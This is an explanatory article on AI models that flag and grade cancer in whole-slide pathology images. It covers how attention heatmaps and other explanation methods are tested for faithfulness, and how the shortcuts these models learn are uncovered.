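# Explanations of AI findings in cancer tissue and their effect on survival prediction and doctors' decisions

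## How AI flags abnormal tissue and who acts on the result

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. In digital pathology, a scanner turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image, a high-resolution scan that a pathologist can read on a monitor and a computer can analyse. AI models now flag suspicious areas in these images, grade tumours and estimate how long patients will survive. Many systems also display an explanation beside the result, usually a heatmap, which is a coloured overlay marking the regions that a method scores as important to the model's output.

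Computer scientists test whether an explanation of an AI finding matches what the model computed. Clinical researchers measure whether doctors who see the explanation make better decisions, including when the AI is wrong. How much a wrong result matters depends on the stage of a patient's care at which the model is used and on who could still catch the mistake.

### From the screening test to the treatment meeting

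England's bowel cancer screening programme is a useful example because its published guidance covers every step. The programme posts a test kit to people's homes every two years, and a laboratory checks the returned sample for traces of blood. The blood may come from a cancer, a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining that can turn into cancer) or something harmless, so a positive result leads only to a further test. The NHS flowchart *Bowel cancer screening: care pathways* (2026) shows that people then have an appointment with a specialist screening practitioner and, if they are fit enough, a diagnostic test, usually a colonoscopy. The colonoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and removes or samples anything that looks abnormal, which provides the first tissue to examine under a microscope. *Bowel cancer screening pathway requirements* (2025) classes this stage as diagnosis, separate from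 the screening test.

The sample reaches the laboratory in formalin, which preserves the cells. A machine then replaces the water in the tissue with molten paraffin wax, and staff cut the hardened block into very thin sections and mount them on glass, according to the US National Cancer Institute's *Pathology Reports*. The routine stain uses haematoxylin to colour the cell nucleus blue-purple and eosin to colour most of the rest pink. In a digital laboratory, a scanner then captures thousands of small images of the slide and stitches them together. One slide at the common 20× magnification takes up about 1 to 2 gigabytes, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (Wang and Odabachian, 2026). US regulators first approved a slide-scanning system for primary diagnosis in 2017.

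The pathologist reads the slide and writes the report, which gives the definitive diagnosis: the type of cancer, its grade (how abnormal the cells look), and whether tumour reaches the cut edge or the lymph nodes. In bowel screening, fewer than 10% of colonoscopy specimens are cancers, according to the NHS guidance *Bowel cancer screening: pathology guidance on reporting lesions* (2024). Among 816,323 non-invasive growths from the programme's first fourteen years, just over 70% were classical adenomas, the ordinary precancerous polyp. Two accredited pathologists must report every cancer at the earliest invasive stage, because pathologists can mistake a harmless distortion in a polyp for invasion. Trained scientists who are not doctors can also report screening polyps independently, under conditions set out in *Preceptorship Stage* (2026) from the IBMS, the professional body for biomedical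 scientists in Britain.

For an adenoma, the size measured by the pathologist helps determine when the next colonoscopy should take place. For a cancer, the screening centre refers the patient to a multidisciplinary team, known in the United States as a tumour board, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists review all the results and plan treatment. Under NHS Scotland guidance, the patient and the clinical team should agree the plan together. The colonoscopist therefore decides what to remove, the pathologist diagnoses it, and the team recommends treatment. The pathologist is the one who uses a tissue model. Because the surgeon and the oncologist work mainly from the written report, the pathologist is best placed to notice the model's errors.

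Most other cancer screening follows the same order. Breast screening starts with an X-ray and prostate testing with a blood sample, and a biopsy follows only if the result is worrying. Cervical screening is the exception because examining cells (cytology) is part of the screening itself. A nurse or doctor collects loose cells from the cervix, though many programmes now test the sample for human papillomavirus first and examine the cells only if they find the virus. Outside cervical cytology, then, an AI model for pathology analyses samples from people whom an earlier test has already singled out.

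### How a model scores a slide

A whole-slide image is far too large for a neural network to process at once, and one patient may have dozens. For *Morphology signal in whole slide image foundation models can automatically triage slides*, Sinha, Yadav and colleagues (2026) assembled 55,597 slides from patients with head and neck cancer at the Mayo Clinic. Patients had 36 slides on average, and one had 154, but only a few slides per patient contained tumour.

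Software first discards the empty background and cuts the tissue into patches, small squares that are often 512 pixels wide. At half a micron per pixel, such a patch is about a quarter of a millimetre wide, and a slide yields thousands of them. A network already trained on large collections of tissue images then converts each patch into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises its appearance. CONCH, a widely used network of this kind, produces 512 numbers per patch. Developers call it a foundation model because it is trained once on broad data and then reused for many tasks.

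Combining thousands of vectors into one answer is difficult because hospital records usually give a diagnosis for the whole slide and do not mark which patches contain the cancer. The standard solution, multiple instance learning, treats the slide as a bag of patches with a single label. In its simplest form, the bag is positive if at least one patch is positive. A model that follows this rule literally keeps only the most suspicious patch, but it trains poorly because it learns from one patch at a time. Averaging all the patches instead would dilute the signal from a small tumour with thousands of patches of healthy tissue.

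Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed an average whose weights the model learns for itself. For a slide with *K* patches and feature vectors *h*₁ to *h*ₖ, the model computes

$$
z=\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k ,\qquad
a_k=\frac{\exp\{w^{\top}\tanh(V h_k)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\{w^{\top}\tanh(V h_j)\}} ,\qquad
\text{slide score}=g(z).
$$

In the second expression, a small network with learned parameters *V* (a matrix) and *w* (a vector) turns each patch's feature vector into a single number. The exponential makes that number positive, and dividing by the total over all patches gives the weights *a*, which sum to one. The model then multiplies each feature vector by its weight and adds the results to get *z*, one vector for the whole slide. A final function *g*, often another small network, converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1. Training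 adjusts all these parts together until the slide scores agree with the slide labels.

If a slide has only three patches, with raw numbers of 2, 0 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives the first patch a weight of about 0.79 and the other two about 0.11 each, so the slide vector is made up mostly of the first patch's vector.

Ilse and colleagues also offered a "gated" version, in which a second small network can scale each component of the raw score up or down. The gate helps because the tanh function alone is nearly a straight line for small values. On breast and colon tissue, their method beat the older ways of pooling patches. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes attention-based multiple instance learning as a standard choice.

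Part of its appeal was that the weights seemed to provide a built-in explanation, since colouring each patch by its weight produces a heatmap. Ilse and colleagues hoped that high weights would fall on the patches responsible for a positive label, but they were careful to call the weights a proxy for patch scores. The formula justifies their caution. Because the weights always sum to one, some patch has the highest weight even on a healthy slide. A weight also measures only how much a patch counted in the average, while the direction in which it moved the score depends on its feature vector and on *g*, so a brightly coloured patch may have pushed the model towards "benign". Heatmaps also cannot remove a limit that Hölscher and Bülow (2024) point out in *Decoding pathology*: these models learn correlations between images and labels, which need not reflect causes.

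### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it does not flag. Most models produce a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a slide is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUC (area under the curve, which many papers write as AUROC) measures performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random disease-free one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

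None of these figures is the chance that a particular flag is correct, which also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 specimens contain cancer and a model has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It would flag 38 specimens with cancer and 96 without, so only 28% of its flags would be correct. A pathologist could mistake the 95% sensitivity for that percentage and trust the flags far too much.

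Experts disagree on judgements such as grading, so researchers often report kappa, which measures agreement between readers after allowing for chance. Kappa is 1 when the readers agree fully. If two pathologists give the same grade to 80% of slides and chance would produce 50% agreement, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6.

Much of the work on AI grading concerns prostate cancer. Pathologists grade it by how far the glands have lost their normal structure, using patterns that now run from 3 to 5. They add two pattern numbers, with the more widespread pattern first, to get a Gleason score. Grade Groups sort these scores into five levels, from least to most aggressive: group 1 is a score of 6 or less, group 2 is 3+4, group 3 is 4+3, group 4 is 8, and group 5 is 9 or 10.

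### Known cancers and unfamiliar tissue

A detector trained on labelled cancers learns to separate the classes in its training data. It can do that very well and still fail on a disease missing from those data because, as Kahya and colleagues explain, a model with a fixed set of diagnoses must assign one of them to every input. A confidence score does not reliably expose the error. One earlier classifier for two types of lung cancer included a purpose-built estimate of its own uncertainty, but it still assigned 21.5% of slides showing other cancers to one of those two types with high confidence.

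In anomaly detection, a model learns what ordinary tissue looks like and flags whatever differs, without training on the disease itself. The largest test of this method on routine specimens is reported in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024). In the stomach and colon biopsies it used, the ten most common findings made up about 90% of cases, and 56 diseases, many of them cancers, made up the remaining 10%. It is nearly impossible to collect enough examples of each rare disease to train a conventional detector.

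For the common findings, the researchers used 1,973 slides from the Charité hospital in Berlin. These findings included some disease, such as chronic gastritis and small benign polyps. The researchers excluded low-grade adenomas from the training data because these shade gradually into high-grade adenomas, which the model has to detect. Another 200 Berlin slides, 100 for each organ, showed uncommon findings and were used only for testing.

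Their best method, outlier exposure, uses other tissue as a substitute for the unseen anomalies. The team used 2,901 slides of tissue such as prostate, kidney, liver and lung, together with normal tissue from the other of the two digestive organs. One network learned to distinguish common stomach patches from this mixture, and a separate one did the same for colon. A boundary around ordinary stomach tissue that is tight enough to exclude small intestine and liver should also exclude a lymphoma. A patch's anomaly score is the probability that the network assigns to "not common", and a slide's score is the average of the highest 10% of its patch scores.

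On the Berlin slides, the AUC was 0.95 for stomach and 0.91 for colon, and it was highest for malignant tumours among the disease groups. The team then ran the same models, without retraining, on 349 slides from a Munich hospital that used a different make of scanner. The AUC stayed almost the same for stomach, at 0.945, but fell to 0.86 for colon. The Munich test was slightly easier than it could have been because the researchers excluded slides with heavy tearing and matched the severity of bowel inflammation to the Berlin set.

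Dippel and colleagues also calculated how many cases the model could clear as free of uncommon findings at a given sensitivity, because a laboratory cannot tell from an AUC how much work it could save.

| Uncommon findings caught | Stomach cases cleared | Colon cases cleared | Colon cases cleared, leaving out two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| 99% | 51.9% | 5.0% | 49.5% |
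| 95% | 72.9% | 38.2% | 85.2% |

The two excluded conditions are pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discolouration of the bowel lining, and intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection that appears as a thin fuzzy line of bacteria on the surface. The model failed to recognise either. It also had trouble with collagenous and lymphocytic colitis, two inflammations that pathologists usually confirm with special stains, and with changes in the layout of the colon's glands, because a single patch is too small to show them. Excluding pseudomelanosis coli is easy to defend because it is harmless, but spirochaetosis is an infection, and the argument for excluding it is that pathologists also tend to miss it on a routine stain.

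Frederick Klauschen, who co-wrote the study, estimated in LMU Munich's *AI in medicine* that AI could diagnose a quarter to a third of cases automatically. The stomach result supports that estimate, but the colon result comes near it only in the right-hand column. Even the 100% row describes only these slides, because the thresholds come from the same data as the results. A model that misses none of 100 uncommon cases could also still have a true miss rate of around 3%. A cleared case can still be diseased. A stomach with bacterial gastritis should get a low anomaly score because gastritis is common, so a second model or a pathologist still has to diagnose common diseases.

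Dippel and colleagues also turned the patch scores into heatmaps. These are tied more directly to the result than attention weights are, because the colours show the same kind of number that the software averages into the slide score. They also checked whether pen marks, blur and other artefacts triggered high scores. Artefacts scored lower than real anomalies but well above ordinary tissue, so some highlighted areas will be artefacts. Patch-level AUCs for artefacts were 0.81 in colon and 0.76 in stomach, against 0.90 and 0.91 for anomalies.

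Anomaly detection remains difficult in pathology. *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025), which compared 23 methods, attributes this to normal tissue that repeats at several scales and abnormal tissue that varies widely in form. Foundation models trained on images and text together have since improved detection. Kahya and colleagues give such a model a few written phrases and one example slide for each known diagnosis, then measure how closely a new slide resembles the nearest description. The system abstains if the resemblance is too weak.

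With two common lung cancers as the known classes, the detector reached an AUC above 0.97 for benign lung conditions. For rare lung cancers it reached 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the best of 40 older methods. At a threshold that let 95% of lung cancers pass, about 23% of the breast cancers in one large collection also passed. The detector does worst on rare cancers that resemble common ones, which are the cases where a pathologist would most want a warning.

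The same kind of model can find ordinary tumours without task-specific training. Sinha and colleagues used such models to compare patches with written descriptions of tumour and other tissue, then ranked each patient's slides by how much tumour they appeared to contain. For 199 patients whose cancer had spread to lymph nodes, the top-ranked slide always contained a metastasis. For 35 patients with ovarian cancer, the models had to select up to nine slides per patient to guarantee that at least one contained tumour, and they often ranked the slide with the most tumour lower than a physician had.

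### What the doctor sees

A pathologist using one of these systems may see any of the following on the screen, alone or together:

- a label, such as "adenocarcinoma" or "suspicious"
- a grade, such as Grade Group 3
- a risk score, for instance the estimated chance that the cancer returns within five years
- a confidence value attached to one of these
- a heatmap over the slide

Pathologists can check some of these outputs more easily than others. Anyone with the training can look at the tissue and dispute a label or a grade. They can't check a risk score this way, because the outcome is years away and the model may use patterns that no pathologist has learned to read. A heatmap shows where to look but not what the model found there. In the workflow that Wang and Odabachian describe, the AI analysis is optional support, and the pathologist's own interpretation goes into the patient's record.

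That arrangement protects patients only if the pathologist judges independently, and researchers have separate terms for the ways this can fail. Over-trust is believing the system is more reliable than it is, while over-reliance is following its advice when it is wrong. Either can occur without the other. A pathologist who over-trusts a model may still catch an obvious mistake, and a sceptical one at the end of a long list of cases may accept a wrong grade to save time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It also covers errors of omission, as when a pathologist skims the half of a slide that the heatmap left blank and misses a small tumour there.

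## Computational tests of whether an explanation matches the model

A pathologist who uses a heatmap to decide where to look assumes that it is faithful, meaning that its colours reflect what the model computed. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a human expert would point to. Suppose a model has learned to recognise the ink with which one hospital marks suspicious slides. A heatmap that highlighted the tumour would look convincing but misrepresent the model. A faithful heatmap would highlight the ink, even though that would look absurd to a pathologist. Pathologists can judge plausibility by looking at the heatmap, but testing faithfulness requires changing the input and recording how the model's output responds.

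### Why attention can mislead

Most explanations of slide models are attention maps, which can mislead. In an invented example, a slide has three patches. The model's final step only multiplies and adds, so each patch has its own cancer score and the slide score is the weighted sum of these scores. A slide score above zero means cancer.

| Patch | Attention weight | Cancer score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
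| A | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | +3 | +0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | +2 | +0.2 |

The contributions add up to +0.5, so the model flags the slide. Patch A is the brightest on an attention heatmap, but it counts against cancer. Patch B has half of A's weight but is the main reason for the flag. A pathologist who checked only the brightest spot would find benign tissue there and might reject a correct result.

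In a model this simple, multiplying each weight by its score solves the problem. Javed and colleagues designed *Additive MIL* to keep that structure, so that software can compute each region's contribution exactly, and reported accuracy similar to that of ordinary models. The restriction lowers accuracy more when the answer depends on how patches combine. In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) built a toy version of this problem from images of handwritten digits, in which a bag was positive if it held two consecutive numbers between 0 and 4. The additive model reached an AUC of 0.77 and a standard attention model reached 0.88. A transformer, in which every patch can affect how the model processes every other patch, reached 0.92. Developers who want that extra accuracy need another way to explain the result.

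### How the other explanations work

Grad-CAM explains a convolutional network that classifies one image at a time, such as a single patch. The network turns the image into a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that record where it detected some pattern. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score for a class responds to each map, then adds the maps together with those responses as weights:

$$
\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad
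\text{heatmap}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)
$$

Here *y* is the class score, *A*ᵏ is the *k*-th feature map and *Z* is the number of cells in the grid. Taking the maximum with zero discards evidence against the class. The software then stretches the grid to the size of the image, which is why Grad-CAM heatmaps look blurred. GradCAM++, a refinement, gives each cell its own weight and separates small, scattered spots better. Both methods depend on gradients, which describe only the effect of a tiny change. A related method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

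Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit shares out its relevance *r* among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

$$
r_i^{(l)}=\sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\; r_j^{(l+1)}
$$

The quantity *q*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* in layer *l* to unit *j* in the next layer. If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit whose relevance is 0.8, they receive relevance of 0.6 and 0.2. Relevance can be negative, so the method separates evidence for a result from evidence against it. Hense and colleagues adapted LRP to slide models by treating the attention weights as constants while relevance is passed backward, and by giving each patch a single total. For the three invented patches, the totals are −0.6, +0.9 and +0.2.

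LIME does not need access to the model's internals. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases* describes its four steps. The software divides an image into small regions, makes many copies with random regions hidden, runs the model on every copy, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's output based on which regions are visible. The weights become the heatmap. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit, so the sum describes the model's behaviour only for images similar to that one. The result also depends on how the software draws the regions.

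SHAP comes from game theory, where the problem is to divide a payout fairly among players who worked together. It adds the features of an input one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages that change over every possible order:

$$
\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[f(\text{features before } i,\ \text{plus } i)-f(\text{features before } i)\big]
$$

A model might output 0 when neither of two regions is visible, 0.2 when only the first is, 0.4 when only the second is, and 1 when both are. The first region adds 0.2 if it is revealed first and 0.6 if it is revealed second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.4. The second region's value is 0.6, and the two values add up to the output of 1. Ten features can be revealed in about 3.6 million orders, so practical versions approximate the average. They also need a substitute for each "missing" feature, usually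 taken from a set of background images, and a different background gives different values.

Concept scores use terms that pathologists already know. Hölscher and Bülow list concept attribution among the most popular kinds of explanation in pathology. In the usual method, researchers collect patches that show a concept, such as "many lymphocytes", and patches that do not, then find the direction *v* that separates the two groups in the network's feature space. The product ∇*f*(*h*)·*v* is positive if a small step in that direction from feature vector *h* raises the class score *f*, and negative if it lowers it. The concept score is the share of images for which the product is positive. The method can test only concepts for which researchers have collected patches. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025)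 instead builds the explanation into the model, which classifies through prototypes, or typical patterns, and lets a user intervene. On two pathology datasets, the model did about as well as the leading slide models.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have altered the model's output. For tissue, a generative network might redraw a patch with smaller nuclei until the classifier's output changes. An expert has to check the redrawn patches because they can look convincing and still be wrong. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns of unrealistic textures and biologically impossible nuclei or tissue layouts. In recent research, *CPathOGen* (2026) addresses how to control where the change occurs and what form it takes, and *SCALE* (2026) works towards counterfactuals of whole slides.

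### Deleting patches and watching the output

If a heatmap ranks the patches correctly, deleting the highest-ranked ones first should make the output fall quickly. Deleting the lowest-ranked ones first should leave it almost unchanged for a long time. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, delete patches in steps of 1% and run the model again after each step. Plotting the output against the share deleted gives one curve for each order, and the faithfulness score is the gap between the areas under the two curves:

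$$
\text{symmetric relevance gain}=\text{area}_{\text{lowest first}}-\text{area}_{\text{highest first}}
$$

With the three invented patches, deleting by attention removes patch A first. The remaining weights grow to 0.75 and 0.25, because they must still sum to one, and the slide score rises from 0.5 to 2.75. The attention ranking therefore fails at the first step, since deleting its top-ranked patch should lower the score. Deleting by contribution removes patch B first, and the score drops from 0.5 to −0.57.

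Slide models suit this test because they accept any number of patches, so the tester can delete patches without replacing them. With an ordinary image classifier, the tester has to fill in the deleted pixels, and the fill may itself change the model's output.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ran the test in 60 settings, combining ten datasets, three designs of slide model and two recent foundation models, UNI2 and Virchow2. They compared six explanation methods and a random ranking. The simplest method, Single, feeds each patch to the slide model alone and uses the output as that patch's score. It did best, with an average rank of 1.8 out of seven, followed by LRP at 2.1 and integrated gradients at 2.8. Attention and two basic gradient methods had average ranks between 4.4 and 5.9, and in several settings attention was hardly better than the random ranking. The choice of foundation model made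 little difference, but the design of the slide model mattered a good deal. LRP was the most faithful method for transformers, and Single was the most faithful for the other two designs.

For a model that predicted survival in kidney cancer, the Single and LRP methods marked similar areas as evidence of high risk, while the attention map marked considerably different structures. Even with a good attention map, a doctor could not have told from the map whether a bright area pointed to longer or shorter survival.

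*xMIL*, an earlier paper from the same research group, reported similar results with an older foundation model and slides that the slide model had classified correctly. The table gives the area under the curve for the transformer when the highest-ranked patches are removed first. A lower area means a more faithful explanation.

| Task | Random | Attention | Single | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer spread in lymph nodes | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
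| Two types of lung cancer | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Papillomavirus in head and neck cancer | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| *TP53* mutation in lung cancer | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Attention did reasonably well at finding metastases, a task that depends almost entirely on identifying tumour tissue. It was close to useless for lung cancer type and for papillomavirus. The group had an interest in the success of LRP because it developed this version, but the larger comparison in 2026 ranked a rival method first overall, which makes the results easier to believe.

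Single has its own weakness, because a bag with one patch is unlike anything in the training data. On one head and neck slide, Hense and colleagues found that every patch scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on its own, although the whole slide scored close to 0. The resulting heatmap is useless because all the patches look alike. The LRP map of a slide that the model had wrongly called virus-negative was more informative, showing evidence for the virus along the edge of the tumour and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist who examined the edge found a high density of lymphocytes, a known sign of the infection.

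All these heatmaps give each patch one number, and a deletion test checks only the order of the numbers. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symb-xMIL* that a heatmap does not show how a model combines evidence from different regions. For example, two patches may matter only when both are present. The *Symb-xMIL* method measures how closely a model's behaviour follows human-readable decision rules.

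### Overlap with what experts mark

Plausibility is easier to measure where pathologists have already outlined the tumour. Researchers choose a threshold to turn the heatmap into a yes-or-no map, then compare it with the outline, usually by intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area both cover divided by the area at least one covers, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap.

Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, measured both plausibility and faithfulness for the same methods. Three convolutional networks learned to detect metastases in 220,026 small patches of lymph node from breast cancer patients at two Dutch hospitals. The overlap figures come only from the patches that the network had classified correctly among 2,847 patches with outlines. To measure faithfulness, the software replaced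 the top-ranked pixels with the image's average colour in 100 steps and recorded the mean fall in the predicted probability of cancer.

| Method | Overlap with pathologists (IoU, best network) | Fall in probability (mean of three networks) | Seconds per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three ways to draw regions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
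| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

GradCAM++ scored highest on overlap and SHAP on faithfulness, so the map that pathologists would find most natural was not the one that tracked the network most closely. An IoU of 0.52 is better than it may sound, because a heatmap and an outline of the same size would each cover about two-thirds of the other. GradCAM++'s lead on overlap is uncertain because it was not statistically significant against SHAP (*p* = 0.12) or averaged LIME (*p* = 0.09). However, the paper also reports non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals for the three methods, which are hard to reconcile with those *p*-values.

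Computing time may determine which method is used in practice. A lymph node slide yields 10,000 to 50,000 patches of this size. On one graphics processor, GradCAM++ would take 10 to 50 minutes to process them all, and SHAP would take about 40 to 200 hours. Costa da Silva therefore suggests GradCAM++ for routine display and SHAP on request for doubtful patches. Nobody has yet tested this scheme with pathologists.

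Even a perfect explanation would not score 1 on overlap, because annotators disagree about where a tumour ends. The labels in this dataset also depend only on whether the central ninth of the patch contains tumour, so a network could classify the patch correctly from its centre and ignore tumour that a pathologist had outlined elsewhere.

Evidence from endoscopy supports a more modest use of plausibility, as a warning sign. Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*, applied four algorithms to 2,133 images of 376 bowel polyps and compared the Grad-CAM heatmaps with outlines of the polyps. In all four, the diagnosis was more likely to be correct when more of the heatmap lay on the polyp. For each additional ten percentage points, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by about 14% to 47%, depending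 on the algorithm. The share of the polyp covered by the heatmap was a poor guide to whether the diagnosis was correct. In the most accurate algorithm, the heatmap tended to cover less of the polyp when the diagnosis was correct. That algorithm's heatmaps highlighted a small part of the polyp, which would lower their IoU score.

These algorithms were weak, the best reaching 79% accuracy and 58% specificity. A heatmap on the bowel wall is still a reason to take another picture, though one on the polyp is only slight reassurance.

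Nobody can outline a gene's activity by hand on a routine slide, but laboratories can measure it point by point with spatial transcriptomics. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used such measurements as an independent check on four breast cancer slides. They trained their model only on a gene's total activity in each block of tissue, then compared its heatmaps with the measured activity at each point. For *FASN*, the correlations for LRP, integrated gradients and Single were between 0.54 and 0.78 on three of the four slides. For *ERBB2*, they ranged from about 0.15 to 0.64. Attention did consistently worse for both genes. The study shows that the check is feasible, but four slides and two genes are too few to estimate how often a heatmap would pass it.

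### Cutting the tumour out of a slide

Ranking tests compare explanation methods, but a hospital considering a product is more directly interested in whether the model's tumour findings depend on the tumour tissue. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a method called HIPPO. HIPPO creates counterfactual slides by removing chosen patches from a slide or adding patches from another one, without redrawing any tissue. A region is necessary for a result if removing it changes the result, and sufficient if adding it to a healthy slide produces the result.

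Researchers trained attention-based models on top of six foundation models to find breast cancer metastases, using a public collection of slides in which pathologists had outlined every tumour. The test set had 49 slides with metastases and 80 without. The best model, built on the foundation model UNI, classified all 129 correctly. The researchers then removed every patch that touched a tumour from the 49 positive slides. The UNI model still classified 27% of these slides as positive, including 41% of those that had contained large metastases. The model built on REMEDIS still classified as positive 23% of the slides that had contained large metastases. The other four models classified between 8% and 14% of all 49 slides as positive.

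To find out what the UNI model was responding to, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed about a millimetre of tissue around each tumour as well as the tumour itself. The share of false alarms fell from 27% to 12%. They then added rings of this surrounding tissue, without the tumour, to healthy slides. The rings alone produced a positive result for an average of 10 of the 49 tumours. A metastasis can alter the tissue around it, so the model may have learned a real sign of disease, or it may equally have learned too loose a boundary for what counts as metastasis. The model's perfect score on the test set did not reveal this behaviour.

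Some models also missed small tumours. The researchers added one patch of tumour, 128 micrometres wide, to each of the 80 healthy slides. The UNI model missed it in 33 of them, while the models built on REMEDIS, Phikon and RetCCL found it every time. This comparison used a single patch and should not be used to decide which model to buy, since the RetCCL model was the least sensitive of the six when the team varied the amount of tumour. In some cases, the team could add up to 1.5 square millimetres of tumour to a slide without triggering a positive result.

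In this work, attention was useful for generating hypotheses. One model missed a metastasis on a slide where its attention fell mainly on fat. Removing the fat corrected the prediction, so the fat had caused the error. The researchers then added the same fat to other slides that the models had classified correctly. The RetCCL model's prediction changed to negative on 5 of 30 slides, and the other models' predictions changed on one or two each. But attention was sometimes misleading in models that predict survival from breast cancer and melanoma slides, where some high-attention regions in high-risk patients lowered the predicted risk.

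Both HIPPO and the deletion test assume that a model behaves normally on an edited slide. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues argue that it does, because the model treats a slide as an unordered set of patches, and any set is a valid input. They are right about the input format, but a slide of pure tumour, or one with a hole where the tumour was, may not resemble anything from training. The near-identical scores that Single gave on one slide are a reason for caution. The results are most convincing when removing a region and adding it elsewhere lead to the same conclusion, as they did for the fat.

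### Putting the explanation into words

In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue that a heatmap, such as a Grad-CAM image, is a measurement rather than an explanation. They define an explanation as a statement in ordinary language about what the model does, which must also predict the model's output on new images. An explanation can therefore be tested and shown to be false.

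They tried this on an openly available model that predicts risk in colorectal cancer. Earlier analyses had suggested that the model gives high scores to aggressive-looking tumour and tumour that invades fat, and low scores to well-organised tissue and tumour with many immune cells. The team built a slide viewer that recalculates the score as the user moves a window across the tissue. Users can informally test a feature's effect by moving the window to include one more feature and seeing how the score changes.

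The tests consistently supported the claim about fat but not the claim about well-organised tissue, because the model often gave healthy glands very high risk scores. A pathologist who had read only the original description would have expected low scores. The attention step may filter out healthy glands on slides that are mostly tumour, but it might fail to do so on slides with little tumour. Lymphocytes lowered the score in many places and raised it in others.

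Trying out windows by hand finds counterexamples but does not show how good a description is overall. To measure that, the team used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that reads images and text. GPT-4o described each of 132 patches, then used a written explanation to guess whether the risk model had scored the patch high or low. A nonsense explanation about cows and camels gave an AUC of 0.55, close to chance. The detailed explanation gave 0.62 across all patches and 0.79 on the 29 with the most extreme scores. Reversing a sensible explanation lowered the AUC on those 29 patches to 0.11, so GPT-4o's guesses depended on the explanation.

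A one-line explanation (tumour raises the score and lymphocytes lower it) did as well as the detailed one. The method can therefore be used to separate sensible explanations from nonsensical ones, but not yet to choose between two reasonable ones. The patches were few and hand-picked, and stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. Still, the AUC of 0.62 is a warning that a plausible-sounding explanation may capture little of a model's behaviour.

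### Shortcuts and hospital signatures

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but has no dependable connection with the disease. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut by adding a blue square, imitating a pathologist's pen mark, to every healthy slide. They then trained a model on the altered collection. It scored perfectly on test slides marked the same way, and its attention maps highlighted the metastases, as a good model's would. Yet removing the metastases did not change its predictions, because it predicted cancer whenever the blue square was missing.

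A heatmap of a cancer slide could not have shown that rule directly, because the feature the model relied on was absent from the slide. HIPPO revealed the rule by showing that no patch had much effect on the model's output. In one cancer slide, the most influential patch changed the output by 0.02, compared with 0.09 for a model trained on the original slides, whose most influential patches were inside the tumour.

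The experiment also weakens an argument in Costa da Silva's paper. In that study, the more accurate networks had heatmaps that overlapped better with the outlines, and the paper presents this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned real signs of cancer. But the blue-square model had perfect accuracy and a plausible map even though it did not use the tumour. The study also compared only three networks.

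Real shortcuts are harder to recognise because they often involve biology. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues examined a model that predicts papillomavirus infection from head and neck cancer slides with an AUC of 0.90. They took the tenth of each slide that LRP ranked highest, counted the cells of each type in it, and grouped the virus-positive slides by these counts. In one group, the model relied on lymphocytes inside the tumour, a recognised sign of the virus. In another, it relied on inflammatory cells outside the tumour, and every slide in that group came from the tonsil.

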